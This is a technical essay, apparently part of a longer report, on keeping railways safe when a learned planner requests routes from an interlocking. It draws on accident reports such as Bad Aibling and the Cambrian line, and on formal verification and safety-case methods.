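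Holding a train can also cause harm. If 60 people a minute arrive on an empty platform with room for 900 and no train comes, the platform is full after 15 minutes. A planner that holds trains elsewhere to restore the timetable cannot take this into account unless its inputs include the number of people or a limit on the interval between trains. When a train is held in a tunnel, the main dangers are heat, smoke and passengers leaving the train. A useful rule is to let a train enter a tunnel only if it can reach a platform or open track on the other side.

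People are tempted to go round the barriers when a level crossing is closed. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung's *Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), Germany's official report on a head-on collision, records that a crossing at the nearby station of Kolbermoor was closed for too long. A signaller had set a departure route too early, and the crossing stayed closed from about 06:38 until the train left at 06:45. The equipment gave no warning that the closure had exceeded its limit, and the rules did not require one for this type of crossing.

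At Kolbermoor, passengers also had to cross a track on foot to reach a train. When two trains met there, the driver of the standing train made sure nobody crossed in front of the other train. The local instructions had no rule for which tracks to use if two passenger trains met unexpectedly. A human signaller might only rarely move a meeting to a different station, but an AI planner could do it several times a day. Before allowing this, the railway has to check that every station has a safe way for passengers to reach both trains.

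Finally, a plan can make drivers approach more red signals. Suppose drivers overrun one in every 50,000 red signals they approach. A plan with 200 such approaches a day would lead to about 1.5 overruns a year, and one with 100 to about 0.7. The interlocking's overlap and flank protection reduce the danger of an overrun, but they cannot stop the train. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on railway accident at Arna station on 22 March 2024* (2025) describes a freight train that passed a red signal. Points led it onto a diverging track, where it hit the terrain around a tunnel and came to rest in the tunnel mouth. A passenger train had stopped inside the tunnel. The authority recommended a new risk assessment for the locomotive type, particularly for situations where staff may have to close valves in the brake pipe. No planner will have data on every brake defect, but it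 can count red-signal approaches and penalise plans that contain more of them.

Some interlockings and ETCS installations already prevent part of this harm.

| Hazard | What an interlocking may do | What ETCS may do |
|---|---|---|
| Train unsuitable for the track | Usually nothing | Stop the train before the unsuitable section, if the trackside sends the limits for size, axle load and power supply and the train's own data are correct |
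| Staff on the track | Refuse routes over a track that the signaller has closed | Withhold the movement authority for a closed track in Level 2 |
| Train held in a tunnel | Keep the entry signal red until there is space beyond the tunnel | Show the driver where not to stop |
| Train held beside a crowd | Nothing | Nothing |
| Long level-crossing closure | Delay closing until the train is near | Nothing that limits the duration |
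| Late platform change | Nothing | Nothing |
| Overrun of a red signal | Keep an overlap free | Brake the train before it reaches the danger point, if its brakes work as expected |

Each of these functions is optional at many sites, so an analysis of a real station has to record which ones exist there and which of them staff can switch off.

### The Bad Aibling collision

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided on the single-track line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor in Bavaria. Eleven people died that day, and a twelfth died two months later. The interlocking had worked correctly and had not cleared the second train to enter the line.

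One signaller at Bad Aibling controlled both stations. Train 79505 was travelling east from Bad Aibling, about four minutes late, and train 79506 was travelling west from Rosenheim. They were scheduled to pass each other at Kolbermoor. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung reconstructed the following sequence.

1. At 06:29 the signaller accepted train 79506 from his colleague in Rosenheim. Probably straight afterwards, he set its route into Kolbermoor and out again towards Bad Aibling, although it was not due to leave Kolbermoor until 06:45.
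2. At about 06:38 he wrongly thought that the trains would meet at Bad Aibling, and he routed train 79505 to track 2 there. He then realised that they were due to meet at Kolbermoor and changed the route to track 1. He did not cancel the departure route at Kolbermoor, and its signal stayed at proceed.
3. From about 06:39 he tried to set the departure route for train 79505. The interlocking refused, because the opposing train already had the right to use the line.
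4. He assumed that the equipment had failed and tried to reset the locking of the line. He combined the reset button with the button for the eastbound signal, which had no effect. The button for the westbound signal would have turned the departure signal at Kolbermoor to red.
5. He used the control panel to check whether the line was clear. It was, because train 79506 was still standing at the platform in Kolbermoor.
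6. At about 06:43 he switched on a substitute signal, an extra light that authorises a driver to pass a red signal. At about 06:45 he did the same at the next signal, between the two stations. He wrote down both times later, from memory.
7. At 06:45 train 79506 left Kolbermoor on time, with an ordinary proceed signal.
8. At 06:46:20 he noticed his mistake and made an emergency radio call. He chose the call for track staff and neighbouring signallers, which train drivers did not receive.
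9. At 06:47:02 the collision caused a short circuit in the overhead line. His second call came after that.

The investigators concluded that the correct radio call could still have prevented the collision.

The signaller had played a game on his phone for about 22 of the 31 minutes before 06:40:47. An analysis by the Technical University of Braunschweig found that playing it contributed directly to his confusion about where the trains would meet. But in *Sicherheitsempfehlungen der BEU nach dem Unfall von Bad Aibling*, Pachl (2019) argues that the game alone does not explain why none of the remaining safeguards made him notice the error.

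The panel was one reason the signaller did not understand the refusal. When a signaller set a route onto the line between Heufeld, the next station west, and Bad Aibling, the track on the panel lit up yellow. When a signaller set one onto the line between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, the track stayed dark. A small lamp showed that this line was locked, but not for which direction. In 1984 the railway's head office had required direction control for such lines, but it let existing installations wait until money was available. According to Pachl, the signaller would have been much more likely to understand the refusal if the panel had had direction indicators.

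The rules were another reason, because they explained what to do after a signaller had identified a fault, but not how to find out whether there was one. Swiss rules tell the signaller to assume first that someone has omitted an operation or that another train is preventing the signal from clearing. The signaller may treat the problem as a fault only after ruling out both. The German infrastructure company adopted the same wording in 2018.

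In STPA terms, the chain began with a route request made too early. The interlocking accepted it because the line was free. A planner could make the same request, and the signaller would be even less likely to know about it because he would not have set the route himself. When the interlocking refuses a route, the signaller's screen should therefore show which train has the conflicting route, when that route was requested and whether a person or the planner requested it. In this case the screen could have shown "79506 has the line from Kolbermoor, route set at 06:29".

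### Overrides while a planner is running

Keeping override commands out of the planner's interface prevents the planner from switching on a substitute signal, but the planner can still make a signaller's override more dangerous.

Suppose the west points of the passing loop stop reporting their position while an eastbound train is waiting at signal A. Staff secure the points by hand for track 1, and the signaller tells the driver to pass the red signal. Because the interlocking did not set route A1 when the planner requested it, the planner treats track 1 as unused and assigns it to a westbound train. The interlocking grants the request for route B1 because track 1 is still clear and no conflicting route is set. Two trains now have permission to enter the same track from opposite ends.

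The order of the signaller's actions prevents this:

1. Stop automatic requests for the whole loop.
2. Cancel any conflicting routes, and block the opposing signals in the interlocking.
3. Confirm that no train has already passed those signals.
4. Only then give the driver permission, with an instruction to go slowly enough to stop short of any obstacle.
5. Keep the block in place until the whole train has arrived.

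At Bad Aibling, the rules already required a reminder and a block on the opposing side, but they were written for two signallers who would inform each other, and one person controlled both stations. Software can enforce this sequence more reliably by keeping the override unavailable until the opposing signal is blocked. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung suggested a similar restriction that would disable the substitute signal when a train has permission to leave from the other end.

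Such a restriction may also prevent a safe movement if the part that reports the opposing signal has failed, and staff will then need to use a slower procedure. The delay is acceptable because it is less harmful than a collision. The investigators noted that only Germany and Austria let signallers use the substitute signal freely without requiring a low speed or driving on sight.

The planner should not recommend overrides either. A message such as "signal A has failed, use substitute signal" would give a signaller under time pressure the same false diagnosis that the signaller at Bad Aibling made on his own. The system can report that it requested A1 and received no confirmation of the points' position. The signaller should decide whether this is a fault, after making the checks that the rules require.

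A planner that causes fewer refusals and deadlocks will also reduce overrides. Railways should count overrides per thousand train movements before and after they introduce the planner. If the rate rises, the planner has made the railway less safe, even if the interlocking has not failed.

### Testing the case for autonomous route setting

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed its concept of autonomous local route setting with the technology company Indra. *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies* (Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano, 2025) examines 3,614 European accident and incident records from 2002 to 2023 to find accidents that the concept might prevent. It links 80 of these records, about 2 per cent, directly to the operation of an interlocking. The 80 include ten collisions and five near misses, and the study reconstructs three of these cases.

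In Sweden in June 2008, a dispatcher took over a shift and found that the display did not show the trains' real positions. While he was correcting it, the telephone support failed. He gave a shunting movement permission to go to a siding at Klockarbäcken, where its supervisor opened the points. About half an hour later, the driver of a passenger train reported a red signal. The display showed no vehicles on the line, so the dispatcher removed a block from the signals. When they stayed red, he told the driver to pass the signal. The driver saw that the points were set for the siding and stopped on them. The shunting movement also stopped.

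Lamm and colleagues attribute this to outdated information and the lack of a separate check. Current information and a separate check were both missing, but an autonomous route setter would not necessarily have supplied them. If it had used the same incomplete train positions, it would have requested a route for the passenger train and been refused. The dispatcher could then have given the same spoken permission. In *Increase Safety in Regional Networks with Decentralization*, which outlines the same concept, Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano say it needs two additional components, one to observe the surroundings and one to keep the data correct. In the Swedish case, these would have mattered more than the route setter.

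The accident at Rybnik Towarowy in Poland in May 2019 began when the signaller sent a locomotive to track 309 instead of track 308, where it was supposed to push a freight train up a gradient. Its driver coupled it to a set of empty wagons on track 309. The two drivers arranged a brake test by mobile phone, and it failed because they were on different trains. They disconnected the brake hoses without looking for the reason. The driver of the freight train then told the other to push at full power. The empty wagons hit the side of the departing train where the tracks meet, and three of them derailed.

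Of the three cases, this one best supports automation, because a system with the correct destination would have sent the locomotive to track 308. However, the signaller had told the driver by voice to pass a shunting signal that prohibited the movement, and a route setter could not have corrected an instruction it never received. Requiring both drivers to confirm the track and train numbers before the brake test would have been a clearer safeguard.

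At Bolna in Norway in May 2022, a freight train entered a passing loop to let a passenger train through on the other track. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on near-collision between freight train and passenger train at Bolna Station* (Statens havarikommisjon, 2023), the last freight wagon still projected into the passenger train's path. The passenger train's driver saw the wagon and braked in time. The report adds that staff used no checklists while arranging the meeting.

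Lamm and colleagues, working from a short notification in the accident database, attribute the accident to incorrectly set points and say that assistance could have avoided it. A planner could have compared the freight train's length with the loop's. It could not have determined whether the driver had pulled far enough forward unless a detector covered the place where the tracks converge. With such a detector, an interlocking could have refused the passenger train's route without a planner.

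The three cases therefore provide little evidence that autonomous route setting would have prevented them. They provide much stronger evidence for better train detection, fewer spoken permissions and explicit checks of train length and destination. A planner may still help indirectly by leaving staff more time for these tasks.

### Scrutiny, workload and skill

Many projects propose that a signaller approve the planner's decisions. This protects against a bad decision only if the signaller has the time, the information and the practice to recognise it.

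If the planner presented a changed plan every minute and a proper check took 40 seconds, the signaller would spend two thirds of the shift checking plans. Most people would then start approving plans after a glance. The Braunschweig analysis of Bad Aibling used the expression "looked but failed to see" for the signaller, who did not notice the lamps showing that the departure signal at Kolbermoor was at proceed. Displaying information is therefore not enough to ensure that a signaller notices it. The case involved one person and one old control panel, so it does not show how often signallers would overlook a planner's mistakes.

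Before a project relies on signallers' approval, it can test how many harmful proposals they catch. In a simulator, it can mix 50 harmful proposals, such as a platform change with 30 seconds' notice, into several shifts of ordinary ones and count how many the signallers reject. If they reject 20, approval stops 40 per cent of such errors under test conditions, and probably fewer on a quiet night when nobody is watching. The project needs a technical control for the errors that signallers miss.

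Too little work is also dangerous. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung put the workload of the signaller at Bad Aibling at about 50 per cent and ruled out overload. Pachl writes that recent accidents caused by signallers' errors in Germany almost always happened at small places where normal work was rather boring. He thinks people's attention drifts when they have too little to do, and that they then make more mistakes when they return to the task. He considers a suitable workload more effective than a ban on phones, which managers can hardly enforce. This is an expert's interpretation of accidents and doesn't compare error rates at busy and quiet workplaces, but it fits the events at Bad Aibling well.

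A planner can make both problems worse. It takes over the routine work and leaves the signaller with the unusual cases, which often arrive together. Giving each signaller a larger area provides more work in quiet hours, but it also increases the number of trains each must manage by hand if the planner fails.

People also get worse at tasks they rarely practise. The signaller at Bad Aibling had never had to make a real emergency call. He had practised the correct call in September 2015, less than five months before the accident, and still chose the wrong one. A yearly exercise in a calm training room was not enough for him. With a planner, ordinary route setting could become rare too. If a station needs 200 routes a day and the planner sets 99.5 per cent of them, people set one a day. Five signallers sharing that work would each set one route every five days.

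These considerations lead to a different division of work from general approval:

- Let the planner carry out routine changes without approval, within fixed limits on platform changes, waiting places and crossing closures.
- Ask the signaller to decide only when a proposal exceeds a limit, and show which limit and which people it affects.
- Offer at least two workable options, because a single proposal with an "accept" button invites acceptance.
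- Schedule regular periods of manual operation, and practise faults and emergency calls in a simulator under time pressure.
- Use one emergency button for everyone who needs to stop, as the German investigators recommended.

Staff attitudes affect whether such a division will work. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight people recruited through the British train drivers' union ASLEF. The group included drivers, route designers and union safety staff, but no serving signaller. They did not want to remove drivers from trains and thought the industry was not ready for it, but they welcomed technology that helps drivers read signs and signals. Signallers might also prefer assistance, but a project team would have to ask them. The interviews cannot show whether people supervise automation well or whether it makes a railway safer.

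### When the planner fails

A planner crash does not affect the interlocking, but it can become dangerous when people have to take over. If a signaller suddenly becomes responsible for 12 trains and needs 45 seconds to understand the situation of each, the last train waits nine minutes for a decision, possibly in a tunnel. The Swedish case shows how much harder a takeover is when the dispatcher's display is out of date.

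The railway therefore has to define in advance what happens, and the plan execution layer has to carry it out without the planner:

1. Detect the failure. The planner sends a regular sign of life, and the layer also checks that plans are recent and that trains are making progress. A planner that sends the same plan forever is still running, but it has failed.
2. Stop accepting new plans, and tell the signaller at once.
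3. Bring moving trains to suitable places, using only the part of the last valid plan that is still within its time limit. An eastbound train in the tunnel before signal A would continue to its platform if A1 is available. A train standing at a platform would stay there.
4. Stop all further automatic requests.
5. Show the signaller each train's position, the routes already set, the requests that still await an answer and the trains that need a decision soonest.

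If a fire, a person on the track or a damaged bridge makes the old plan unsuitable, the signaller must be able to skip the third step and stop automatic requests immediately.

In the DLR concept, Lamm and colleagues define an autonomous system as one that no outside intervention can override. This definition needs correcting, because a route setter built that way could keep sending trains towards a crowded platform and the signaller could not stop it. Signallers therefore need a command that places an area under manual operation, like the one in EU-Rail's 2026 draft.

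Restarting the planner needs the same care, because its record of the railway is out of date. The signaller may have closed tracks, moved trains under special procedures or promised a track to maintenance staff. The planner has to load the current state from the interlocking and the list of restrictions from the signaller's system. It should then run for a few minutes without sending requests, so the signaller can compare its plan with the actual situation. Only the signaller should return control to the planner, one area at a time, starting with an area where no train is moving under an override.

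## Verifying the interlocking and its data

If a safety argument does not rely on the planner, the interlocking has to be safe for every sequence of requests the planner could send. Tests can cover only a small part of these sequences. The passing loop has 16 commands, one to set and one to cancel each of its eight routes, so there are 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of ten commands. Running them all at a thousand tests a second would take 35 years, even without varying the timing of the commands or the positions of the trains. Engineers therefore need mathematical proof as well as tests, and they have to know which part of the interlocking each proof covers.

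### Four parts and their evidence

*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) describes Solid State Interlocking (SSI), the most common computer-based interlocking on British main lines. An SSI repeatedly reads the state of the detectors, points and signals, works out its response, and sends commands to the equipment. Reading and sending work the same way at every station, but each station has its own rules for working out the response.

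| Part | What engineers must show | When they must show it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic logic | The program applies any correct set of station data as intended | For each version of the product |
| Site-specific data | The routes, conflicts and conditions match the station and the signalling rules | For each station and each change |
| Hardware | The computer runs the program correctly or fails to a safe state | For each type of hardware |
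| Field equipment and wiring | Each command and report reaches the right device | For each station, on site |

Proving one part correct does not prove the others correct. Even if the loop's data has no errors, the interlocking will register the west points as normal when they are in reverse if an installer has swapped two wires there.

For the logic and data, these are the main properties:

- Points never move under a train or while a route locks them.
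- A signal shows proceed only if the route beyond it is locked, with its points in position and its track clear.
- The signal returns to red once the train has passed it.
- The interlocking releases the sections of a route in order, behind the train.
- The interlocking never locks two conflicting routes at the same time.

The last property is easy to write in logic, using the definition of a conflict from Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*:

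```
conflict(r, q)  =  r ≠ q, and some section of track belongs to both r and q

in every state, for all routes r and q:
    conflict(r, q)  →  not (locked(r) and locked(q))
```

A1 consists of the west points and track 1, and B1 of the east points and track 1, so they conflict because they share track 1. The definition gives 14 conflicts among the 28 pairs of routes on the loop, the same 14 as the control table. It would miss a conflict that comes only from an overlap or flank protection. A program could then prove the property for an interlocking that allows a dangerous combination of routes, so signalling engineers have to review the properties as carefully as the data.

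### Namêche: searching every reachable state

A model checker is a program that searches all the states a model can reach. It either confirms that a property holds in all of them or shows a sequence of steps that violates it. Busard and colleagues used one on the SSI data for Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes, 7 sets of points and 7 track circuits.

Busard and colleagues used a translator to turn the station's data into a model of the interlocking. Two simulated trains moved over the layout, and a simulated controller could request any one route at each step. They took the layout from a separate source and wrote the properties to be checked by hand from the track plan. If they had derived everything from the interlocking data, a conflict missing from that data would also have been missing from the properties.

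The verification used 132 properties that must hold in every state and 7 about how one state follows another. Some ruled out accidents, such as two trains being in the same place, so a violation reveals a danger. Others were single rules, such as two particular routes never being set together, and a violation of one of these helps engineers find the faulty line of data.

To test the method, Busard and colleagues put errors into the data. When they gave one set of points the wrong locking variable, the model checker found a sequence in which the points moved under a train. When they left out the lock on one section of a route, it found a collision between two trains travelling in opposite directions. A reviewer might notice either error, but errors that appear only when several commands overlap are much harder to find by hand because the number of combinations grows quickly.

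Checking the 132 properties took less than 15 minutes. The other seven took about 100 hours with the standard program and 10 hours with a customised one. The search also produced a list of compatible routes that a planner's developers could use. At Namêche, 32 combinations of three routes can be set together, but no combination of four can, so a plan that requires four at once will always fail.

The result depends on these assumptions:

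- No neighbouring interlocking affects the station.
- Signals are either red or green, and drivers obey them.
- A train may wait at a green signal but never stops after passing it.
- Train speed, level crossings and the special locking against head-on movements are outside the model.

For a learned planner, cancellation may be the most important gap. Busard and colleagues list four states for a route (idle, commanded, proved and occupied) but do not mention cancelling one. A project whose planner often revises its plans should add cancellation, approach locking and the release timer to the model before relying on such a result.

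### Proof for every request sequence

Interlockings for large stations have too many states to search exhaustively. Those that Iliasov and colleagues verify have around 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, so their tool, SafeCap, uses induction. It proves that a property holds when the system starts and that every possible update of the system's state preserves it. The property therefore holds after any number of updates in any order.

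One property to prove is that routes A1 and B1 are never locked together. Only the updates that lock A1 or B1 could break it, and neither can, because each first requires the other route to be free. If the row for B1 lacked the entry "A1", the proof would fail at the update that locks B1. The proof assumes nothing about earlier requests, so it holds even for an erratic planner.

With about 50 properties and 10,000 updates, SafeCap must complete about 500,000 small proofs. It fails on fewer than one in 10,000 of the provable ones, which leaves engineers at most about 50 false alarms to examine. By 2021 Iliasov and colleagues had applied it to 26 British interlockings. It found errors, deliberate exceptions such as letting one train couple to another, and what they call vulnerabilities, where the data would allow something dangerous if another rule, perhaps for a distant part of the layout,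 did not happen to prevent it. An engineer who later changed that other rule could create a hazard without noticing. At that time SafeCap supplemented manual checks and tests, and its developers were preparing the safety case for replacing some of them.

In the B method, engineers prove the software's safety properties as they develop it. They begin with an abstract model, for instance one in which the interlocking only locks and releases routes, and prove the properties for that model. They then add points, detectors and timers in steps called refinements, and prove that each step preserves what they have already shown. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), a signalling system developed this way runs on more than 100 metro lines.

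Stock, Leuschel and Mashkoor (2025) explain in *Failure divergence refinement for Event-B* that the standard refinement proofs in Event-B, a modelling language related to B, preserve safety but not the guarantee that something useful eventually happens. This affects planners because a refinement could accidentally make the interlocking refuse A1 forever, and every safety proof would still succeed. The paper offers a stricter automatic check that finds such lost behaviour in models with a finite number of states.

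A proof for one station has to be repeated for the next. *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024) describes how the Italian network operator RFI wants to avoid this by verifying its generic logic once for all stations. This is difficult because no algorithm can settle such general questions in every case. Even with a complete generic proof, each station's data would still have to be verified separately.

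The verification programs can also be wrong. Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues (2022), in *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies*, note that model checkers contain bugs and that some run in a mode that searches only some of the states. When a model checker finds a violation, engineers can replay it, but when it finds none, it usually gives no evidence. Seisenberger and colleagues propose that it should then produce a certificate that a small, formally verified program can check. Sha's verified check on a fast sorting program works the same way.

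When a proof fails, the counterexample can be hard to interpret because it may contain thousands or even millions of true-or-false values. Eriksson's method translates the relevant ones into railway terms. In his example, he removed the check that track 1 is clear from the rule for signal 21. The method reported that signal 21 showed proceed and that the route to signal 31 was unsafe because track 1 was occupied. It also identified the track-circuit input that showed the track was occupied. However, it produced two other branches of explanation that did not lead to the error, so an engineer still has to recognise the right one. The evidence so far consists of small examples.

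### Past service with a different source of requests

Suppliers can also support a safety case with an interlocking's service record, such as Short's estimate of 410 million operating hours. Signallers or timetable-based software presumably sent the requests in most of those hours. A learned planner may send more requests, in unfamiliar sequences and with more cancellations, so the record may not apply when one is used.

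Suppose an interlocking has an error that releases points too early if a cancellation arrives during a particular processing step, and one cancellation in 10,000 arrives during that step. With the same interlocking, the error occurs about once in 14 years if signallers cancel two routes a day, but about once every 50 days if a planner cancels 200 a day.

Before using an interlocking's past service as evidence, a project should compare the pattern of requests it received then with the pattern the planner will produce. The comparison should cover the number of requests per hour, the share cancelled, the time between commands, the combinations of routes set together and the number of cancellations with a train nearby. The service record is not evidence for any planner behaviour outside the patterns it contains.

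Stress tests can fill part of the gap. They should run on the real interlocking hardware with the station's data, and a separate program should check the safety properties after every step. Useful tests include:

- bursts of requests at many times the expected rate
- conflicting requests, such as A1 and B1, in the same processing cycle
- a cancellation at each stage of setting a route, followed at once by a request for the alternative
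- requests that arrive just as a train enters or leaves a section
- lost, repeated and reordered messages
- requests during a restart of any connected system
- recorded output from several versions of the planner, including badly trained ones

The tests and the proof cover different risks. The inductive proof covers every order of requests but assumes that the computer processes them as the model describes. Stress tests show what happens when messages queue up or the processor runs out of time. The request limits in the plan execution layer make overload less likely, but the interlocking has to stay safe without them. If its safety depends on them, the limits are a safety function and need their own evidence.

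### The Cambrian line, 2017

On 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without the temporary speed restrictions for seven level crossings. The line uses ETCS Level 2, which sends restrictions to the train by radio, so there were no signs beside the track. One train travelled at about 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h, which was set to give people at a crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch reconstructed the failure in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019).

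1. Just after 23:00 the evening before, a train requested part of a movement authority that it had already released and that now belonged to another train. The programmers had not foreseen this, and the radio block centre restarted as a precaution.
2. The restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory. A separate server should have sent them again.
3. One part of the server's software had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database, so it sent nothing.
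4. The same part supplied the signallers' display, which went on showing every restriction as active. The button for resuming traffic was also available.
5. The signallers had no sign of a fault and let trains run. The next morning three drivers passed without reporting anything, and the fourth reported the problem.

The server met only SIL 2, while speed supervision required SIL 4. The supplier, Ansaldo STS, intended to make up the difference by having signallers check the display. That could work only if the display was independent of the software that sent the restrictions. There was no written requirement for this independence, and neither the hazard analysis nor the tests revealed that the display depended on that software.

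Much of the safety documentation came from a French high-speed project that was still in development, which made the problem harder to notice. The French project later removed the weakness by moving the restrictions to memory that survives a restart, but Ansaldo considered this change unnecessary in Wales because signallers checked the display there. RAIB reminded safety assessors to make sure that a product's previous use is comparable to the planned one.

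RAIB made five recommendations:

- Network Rail, which owns the line, should have a mandatory procedure for its duties when it buys safety-critical software.
- The supplier, by then part of Hitachi, should review its safety processes, including separate data paths and protection against corrupted data.
- The industry should share lessons from software failures across engineering disciplines.
- Staff should save the data that investigators need. On the Cambrian line they had deleted the database while restoring the service, so RAIB could not confirm the corruption.
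- The supplier should provide a technical solution that meets SIL 4.

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, followed up each recommendation. ORR (2020) recorded the supplier's review as implemented, and ORR (2021) did the same for the procedure for saving data. Stewart (2023) closed the recommendation on buying software, and Stewart (2024) closed the other two. Since May 2022 the radio block centre has kept the restrictions in permanent memory. According to Stewart, tests contributed little to the claim that the new software is dependable, because they cannot guarantee how software behaves. The claim rests on compliance with development standards. Earlier editions of those standards also applied to the original software, so a project should seek proof of the critical property as well as compliance.

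The incident shows how an unforeseen request can expose an old error, although no planner caused it, since the control system had no automatic route setting. The radio block centre was restarting 10 to 12 times a year. If a planner had produced ten times as many of the situations that trigger a restart, the faulty server could have lost the restrictions on ten times as many occasions.

### Data the planner and interlocking can share

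The planner and the interlocking need much of the same data. Sharing it is acceptable if the planner can only read it and somebody checks it against another source.

| Shared data | How one error could defeat both systems | Separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Layout, routes and conflicts | The planner proposes a dangerous combination and the interlocking grants it | Proof against a layout from another source, then tests on site |
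| Track occupancy | The planner sends a train to an occupied track that both systems treat as clear | Safety evidence for the detectors, and checks on the order in which they change |
| Speed restrictions | The train runs too fast while the planner and the display show the restriction as active | Reading back what the radio block centre holds, by a separate path |
| Track closures | The planner and interlocking both treat a track with staff on it as open | Confirmation from the staff themselves |

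A learned planner makes some data errors more dangerous because it searches for spare capacity, which is what a missing restriction looks like. In the shorter loop described earlier, the overlap of A1 rules out B2. Suppose the data omit this overlap. Under the old timetable the two trains arrived several minutes apart, so nobody ever requested both routes at once. The planner's developers generate its model from the same data, so the planner brings both trains in together to save time at every meeting. The interlocking grants both routes, and if the eastbound train then overruns signal E1, it can hit the westbound one.

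To find errors, developers can run the planner in simulation, list every combination of routes that it uses but the old timetable did not, and have a signalling engineer check each one against the track plan.

Automatic checks of the data can start while engineers are still drawing the station. RailCons' *Tools for static railway infrastructure analysis* describes software that looks for missing entries, such as when a route crosses a section but the route's row does not require that section to be clear. For a station design with 42 routes, a full check took 4.6 seconds, and a recheck after a small change took 0.6 seconds. If the drawing is wrong, the data may still match it, and only an on-site inspection will reveal the error.

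ETCS data need similar checks. In 2019 a French high-speed train under ETCS Level 2 crossed points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, where the limit was 100 km/h. Investigators recommended including tests and formal proof in assessments of how ETCS data are validated. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a tool for this at CLEARSY. The tool uses B's notation to state rules about the data, for example that two transponders in the same group must be at least five metres apart, and a solver looks for violations.

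Lecomte and Germain collected 147 rules from the ETCS specifications. Only 43 can be checked with a model of the track alone, and 22 of those were ready. The other 104 need decoded messages, a simulation of the onboard computer or knowledge of operating procedures. In a trial with 42 rules, including some of CLEARSY's own, the solver reported violations of seven, all of which matched errors the team had planted. Another 28 rules held, and the remaining seven had no relevant data. Reporting these last seven separately is good practice, because a rule with nothing to check is easily mistaken for one that the data satisfy.

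A large language model drafted the rules, and the solver and human reviewers check its work. The solver can find data that break a rule, but it cannot check whether the rule matches the meaning of the specification. Human review is therefore essential, and it was still under way.

Data must also stay correct through restarts and updates. On High Speed 1, the line from London to the Channel Tunnel, the interlocking stores the speed restrictions, and the control system loads them from there when it restarts. A planner should likewise load its data from the safety system's verified copy. Each copy should carry a version number, and if the planner's number differs from the interlocking's, the plan execution layer should stop sending the planner's requests until the versions match.

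## Writing the safety argument

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. For a railway, the evidence may include a proof of the station data, a hazard table and test reports. These do not show that the railway is safe until engineers explain what each is evidence for and why together they are enough. When a learned planner sits above the interlocking, engineers must also persuade an assessor to accept a component whose decisions nobody can fully explain.

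### Claims, reasons and evidence

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such an argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s. The definitions here come from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A "goal" is a claim, a "strategy" explains why several smaller claims support a larger one, and a "solution" points to an item of evidence. Authors can also attach a context, which limits where a claim applies; a justification for a choice they made; or an assumption, which is a statement they deliberately leave unsupported.

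For the passing loop, the top of the tree could look like this:

The main claim is that it is acceptably safe to let the learned planner request routes at the passing loop. This claim covers only the specified layout, trains, versions of the interlocking and its data, and list of permitted commands. The reason for the claim is that a dangerous plan can cause harm only if the interlocking fails to stop it, is bypassed, has no rule against it, or has been corrupted.

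   Claim 1:  The interlocking prevents the hazards assigned to it.
   Claim 2:  Nothing bypasses the interlocking.
   Claim 3:  Other controls deal with the hazards outside its rules.
   Claim 4:  The planner cannot corrupt the interlocking.
```

The four claims are enough only if they cover every way a dangerous plan could cause harm. The interlocking either has a rule against such a plan or has none. If it has one, the plan can cause harm only if the interlocking applies the rule wrongly, never receives the request, or no longer works as its engineers designed it.

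The engineers divide each claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. One smaller claim under Claim 1, for example, is that the interlocking refuses B1 while A1 is set. The formal proof of the station data and the record of an on-site test support it. The proof assumes that the track plan matches the real track. This is too important to leave as an assumption, so the engineers should make it a separate claim and support it with a site inspection.

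In GSN, a claim cannot support itself, even indirectly, but a project that uses a learned planner can easily make this mistake. It may argue that the planner needs no safety evidence because the interlocking is dependable, and that the interlocking is dependable because it has run for years without an accident. That record supports this argument only if the planner's requests resemble those the signallers made, which is a claim about the planner. To avoid this circularity, the project has to either verify the interlocking for every possible sequence of requests or provide evidence about the planner.

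The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and recommends that reviewers argue against it. Reviewers can add counter-claims to the tree itself. For example, a reviewer could attach "the proof and the interlocking data come from the same faulty track plan" to the claim about B1, and the authors would have to answer with evidence or change the claim.

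### Evidence and likely defects

| Claim | Main evidence | Likeliest defect |
|---|---|---|
| The interlocking prevents the hazards assigned to it | Safety case of the product, proof of the station data, on-site tests | An error or a forgotten exception in the station data |
| Nothing bypasses the interlocking | List of every interface and command, attempts to send forbidden commands, override procedures | A command that relies on a person's check, left open to the planner |
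| Other controls deal with the hazards outside its rules | Hazard table with a control, evidence and a responsible person for each entry | A control that exists only as an instruction to "monitor" |
| The planner cannot corrupt the interlocking | Network design, access rights, overload tests, security assessment | A shared connection for maintenance or data updates |

Station data are the most likely weak point under Claim 1 because engineers write new data for every site. In trials on six British interlockings, Iliasov and colleagues used their SafeCap prover and consistently found the known errors, some planted and others made by accident in data that were not in service. The prover took minutes, while manual checks and tests would have taken weeks. Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky have since described the method's formal foundations in *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (2025).

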